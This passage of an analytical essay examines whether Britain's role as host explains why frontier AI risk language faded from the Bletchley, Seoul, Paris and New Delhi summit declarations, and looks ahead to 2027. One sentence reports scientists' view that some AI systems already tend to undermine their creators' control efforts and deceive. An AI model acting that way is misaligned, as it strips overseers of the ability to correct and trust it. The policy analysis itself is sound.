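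Sunak seems to have had two motives, concern about the danger and ambition for Britain. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce worried that better AI models of biology could make biological threats worse. It wanted a neutral body to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak also said in the same month that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Frontier risk suited Britain, a middle-sized country, because no other government had taken the lead on it and Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London.

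The British government already had links to the scientists behind IDAIS. Bengio joined the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the month before the first dialogue. Computer Weekly reports that the taskforce's researchers included people with experience at CHAI, Russell's research centre. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also Sunak's representative for the summit, and another member was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

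Given these links, scientists could still have influenced the frontier-risk agenda even if it depended on Britain as host. Bengio and others may have individually helped to persuade Britain before they met as a group.

Sunak used his position as host to push for particular words. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch reported that he was pressing other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the word "catastrophic" stayed in the final declaration. As far as the public record shows, no government pressed for it in Paris, and Britain did not mention it when publicly criticising the Paris text.

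### What France wanted

President Macron wanted above all to present France as a good place to invest in AI. The day before the summit opened, he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, according to Torchio. In his speech he answered Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug" to promote France's nuclear electricity. He also described a European model of AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS points out that he chose these goals over safety, trustworthiness and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

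France also had a national AI company to consider. Mistral publishes open models, and the Ditchley plan would have been especially hard on those. French sympathy for open models predated the Paris summit. Jean-Noël Barrot, who was foreign minister by February 2025, had signed Mozilla's statement on openness in 2023.

The organisers also wanted a much bigger meeting than Bletchley, which Britain had limited to about 100 people, mostly from countries with advanced AI industries. CSIS thinks the far longer French guest list made agreement much harder but helped France attract interest and money.

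Some of the organisers doubted that the danger was real. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. In his commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that delegates heard the same message from the opening address onwards, and that people who wanted to discuss new security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to meet in hotels around the city. He signed the scientists' next statement five months later, so he is not a neutral witness, but the programme and the declaration broadly support his account.

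Given these aims, France had little reason to include catastrophic risks in the first draft. Doing so would have worried investors, irritated supporters of open models, and committed France to a view that its envoy thought unfounded.

### Where the explanation fits badly

The best evidence for the host explanation is that France had left "safety" out of the summit's title more than five months before Americans elected Trump. When the ministers at Seoul announced their plan for thresholds in May 2024, they already called the next meeting "the AI Action Summit in France". The summit's working group on governance, whose subject went far beyond frontier AI, met for seven months, so it must also have started by about July 2024.

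France's record fits the view that the host matters most. France accepted strong language on severe risks as a guest, when it joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and wrote weak language as the host in Paris. Macron was president throughout, so a change of leader cannot account for the difference. France may not have shared the priorities of the earlier texts, since a government can easily sign a text without doing so, especially one that requires so little of it. But its signatures do rule out the idea that French officials found the language on severe risks unacceptable.

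The Seoul summit is harder to explain by Britain's role as host, because Britain was still a co-host but the agenda had already begun to widen. The summit's title had dropped the word "safety", as the Paris title did, and the ministers put "innovation and inclusivity" next to safety in the title of their statement. The leaders' declaration scored only one point more than the Paris text, so having Britain as a co-host evidently did not guarantee a strong main text.

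South Korea's part in the Seoul summit is some evidence that the frontier-risk agenda did not depend on Britain as host. The ministers' statement earned 14 points, the most of any summit text, so at least one other host was comfortable with the subject. But the summit doesn't show whether South Korea would have pursued it without Britain.

In the early Paris draft that Hersey quotes, governments promised to monitor how companies were keeping their safety pledges. France and India were responsible for the drafting, so they had presumably accepted that sentence at first. If another government then had it removed, the hosts were not the only ones moving the text away from frontier risk.

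The biggest difficulty is that Britain's own priorities had changed. Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Sunak's in July 2024. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the month before the Paris summit, treated AI as critical to the government's aims, especially growth. Shearer and Davies (2025) write in *Code Dependency* that the plan also made explicit an ambition for British companies to challenge Silicon Valley. Macron could have said much the same about France. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

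Starmer's ministers were still concerned about catastrophic risks, though. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Britain also gave national security as one of its two reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. If Starmer had hosted the summit in February 2025, the declaration would probably have covered weapons and cyberattacks, and possibly loss of control, as well as a good deal about growth. It would probably not have included compulsory registration or safety cases, which even Sunak had not put in a summit text.

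The explanation therefore fits Sunak's government better than Britain in general. Sunak cared about frontier risk and had the power to make it the summit's subject, but his successor had other priorities even before France held its summit.

### America, DeepSeek and the race for investment

Vice-President Vance's speech, which many people remember Paris for, cannot have caused the declaration's omissions, because he gave it on the last day, long after the wording was almost final. It was his first speech abroad in office. He told the other leaders, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," warned that hasty legislation could kill AI, and attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke for the EU.

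The new administration might have had an effect earlier, because other governments had known since November 2024 that Trump was coming back. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the Paris summit was partly about adapting to "post-election political realities". That may be true of the mood at the summit, but the declaration does not look like an attempt to please the Americans.

The change of American administration matters more than the change of host, because it limited what any host could have achieved. Sunak had a willing partner in Washington in 2023, when Vice-President Harris came to his summit. A British host in February 2025 would have faced an administration that, according to The Times, did not want existential risk mentioned. Britain probably could not have kept the warning in the text and also secured the American signature.

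DeepSeek's low-cost open model R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Governments might have concluded from it that dangerous capabilities would soon be cheap and available to anyone, as Bengio feared, or that countries other than the United States could still catch up. Von der Leyen told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", which is closer to the second view.

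DeepSeek appeared too late to have shaped the French programme, though it might have affected the drafting. The draft EU governments saw on 14 January would help settle whether it did, because it predates both the model's release and the inauguration. That draft does not seem to be public, unless it is the early one Hersey quotes.

Competition for investment began well before January and affected nearly everyone. Besides Macron's €109 billion, the EU announced a total of about €200 billion in Paris, and Starmer's government was also looking for growth. This competition helps explain what hosts wanted more than it competes with the host explanation. By 2025 almost any government hosting a summit would have been tempted to use it to attract investment.

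Inviting more participants may have mattered as much as any of these factors. The organisers of a 2026 international meeting on AI governance held six months of consultations beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

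A government that puts capacity first may still care about safety, and submissions of this kind are not a representative sample. Even so, many countries have no frontier developers and worry more about being left behind. A summit that invites a hundred governments is therefore likely to end up focusing on access to AI, whoever hosts it, unless the host works hard to prevent that. Sunak had avoided the problem by inviting fewer countries.

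### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South, as Fortune notes. The factors peculiar to France no longer applied. If Macron's investors, Mistral or Bouverot's scepticism had been the main obstacle, frontier risk might have returned to the agenda.

The frontier-risk agenda did not depend on Britain as host. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Governments organised the text around seven themes, including skills, energy and access to computing. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies, as well as a new Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text.

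It scores 3 points under the scoring rule. Two are for the principle that humanity should share the benefits of AI. The third is for research, which is generous scoring, and is given because the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It contains none of the other ten requests.

| Text | Host | Points (out of 35) | Without shared benefits (out of 32) | US joined | Britain joined | China joined |
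|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Britain | 9 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | South Korea and Britain | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and Britain | 14 | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris declaration | France, with India | 5 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | India | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The governments also left out Bengio's safety report again, although the announcement of its new edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), on 3 February had said its findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. A second omission, under a different host, makes it less likely that French doubts about extreme risks alone explain the first.

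As in Paris, negotiators settled the content before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft from 10 February, nine days before the summit's main day, and differs from the final text only in small corrections. If anyone had proposed stronger language on risk, negotiators had dropped it by then.

Far more governments signed the New Delhi Declaration. The published list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency that funds farming, and by 24 February the total had reached 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). China, Russia, Iran, France and the United States are all on the list. The simpler reading of the American signature is that the declaration made no demands of the United States, though MeriTalk interprets the signature as part of a global shift towards voluntary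 safety measures.

Britain's signature is the most revealing. Starmer's government had turned down the Paris text partly because it did not do enough on national security. A year later, the same government endorsed a declaration that does not mention national security and contains even less about risk. The security objection may have been sincere in 2025, but Britain did not make it a condition for signing at every summit.

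France and India had already widened the summits' focus to development together in Paris, where the declaration named no frontier risk. *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), in the Indian magazine The Week, therefore overstates the change in New Delhi when it describes the earlier summits, including Paris, as emphasising frontier risks and India as widening the view to development. The contrast is fair for Bletchley.

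The technical work on frontier risk evidently did not need a British host or a mention in the declaration. People who worked on frontier risk still came to New Delhi, where Stuart Russell spoke at a session held by AI Safety Connect on 20 February, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The network of national AI institutes had just agreed on some principles for evaluating models, such as reproducibility, and planned to continue the discussion at the summit, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

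We cannot tell from the New Delhi summit whether the host or the American administration mattered more, because Britain was not the host and Biden was no longer president. The summit does suggest that Britain under Sunak, rather than France, was the exception among hosts.

### Progress outside the summits

The dialogues continued without a friendly summit to address. The scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with two local research institutes as partners. They focused on deception and wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS, they asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

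They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Two signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, so the dialogues had kept their access in China. There is no sign that any government has since adopted the verifiable red lines.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum held it with an Oxford research group, not with the British government, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This time the scientists focused on people who misuse AI. They expected that within a year groups or individuals with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the hacking abilities of states, and they thought biological misuse would follow soon after.

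The London requests are narrower than the earlier ones and easier to act on. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, reproduces the statement in full. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its wider release may have to wait. They wanted these rules set in a "legal compact" because they considered voluntary promises inadequate. They also wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, and trusted defenders to get early access so they could repair weaknesses first.

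The scientists also addressed open models, which they had avoided in Beijing and Venice. They recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but admitted that this would not be a lasting solution on its own.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had similarly argued after Paris that safety needed its own channels, separate from the broad summits, and that rival states might first cooperate against criminals and terrorists, since all of them had a lot of digital infrastructure to protect. In London the scientists gave the United States and China a special responsibility for that kind of cooperation. Such an agenda depends much less on who hosts a summit than on whether those two governments want it.

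Singapore also took up part of the research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, includes chapters on assessing the risk of loss of control and on secure facilities for testing models. Because it covers research priorities, it doesn't commit any government to a rule.

The United States made the clearest advance on one of the twelve requests. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promises implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

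The scientists had also asked for outside audits, but this resemblance to the White House plan is weak evidence that they influenced it. Audits are an ordinary way to check companies, the ministers at Seoul had supported external evaluations, and Amodei had called for something similar after Paris. No one has identified a link between the dialogues and the plan. The scientists wanted the audits to be compulsory and to apply in China as well.

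The audits are stronger evidence against the idea that the agenda depended on Britain as host. The United States, which refused to sign in Paris, obtained them at home without a summit or British involvement. France's priorities for the 2026 G7 showed that its position had changed too. Governments that had seemed uninterested took up parts of the agenda within two years, so their interest probably depended on the technology and domestic politics as well as on who chaired the meeting.

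### Britain and Switzerland in 2027

Britain will soon have another chance. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, announced that he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

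- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These overlap with what the scientists had asked for on audits, emergencies and shared benefits. Burnham did not propose registration, safety cases or specific red lines, but he wanted countries to "draw a line in the sand" on human control. His government has promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

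Burnham attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and his office's account does not mention the dialogues. In a letter he had asked it to publish, the institute judged, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). There is no need to assume that Burnham's officials drew on the scientists' London statement, which came seven months earlier and also uses the word "compact". That is a common word for an agreement, and the institute was a named and better-placed source inside the government.

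The plan partly supports the host explanation, because Britain has again chosen frontier risk when it had an agenda to set. But Burnham was responding to new evidence and to a cyberattack on the pensions ministry that he thought AI had assisted, and a different government might have done the same. Chairing will also not be enough on its own. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board.

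The 2027 AI summit will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to contribute through preparatory events.

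Safe use is a broader and milder subject than frontier risk. A country could promote it through training and consumer protection without asking anything of the largest developers. But the Swiss organisers have deliberately left the programme open enough to respond to new developments. In New Delhi, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced the venue and said the summit would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The two priorities the government set in August do not mention law. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) refers only to "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that should last beyond the summit.

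G20 leaders meet in November 2027, so a Swiss host and a British host may each produce a text on AI within five months of each other. The technology will be much the same at both meetings, and the American president should be the same. If only the British text deals with loss of control, that would support the host explanation more strongly than anything in the series so far. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the G20 is a far smaller group than the one that will probably gather in Geneva.
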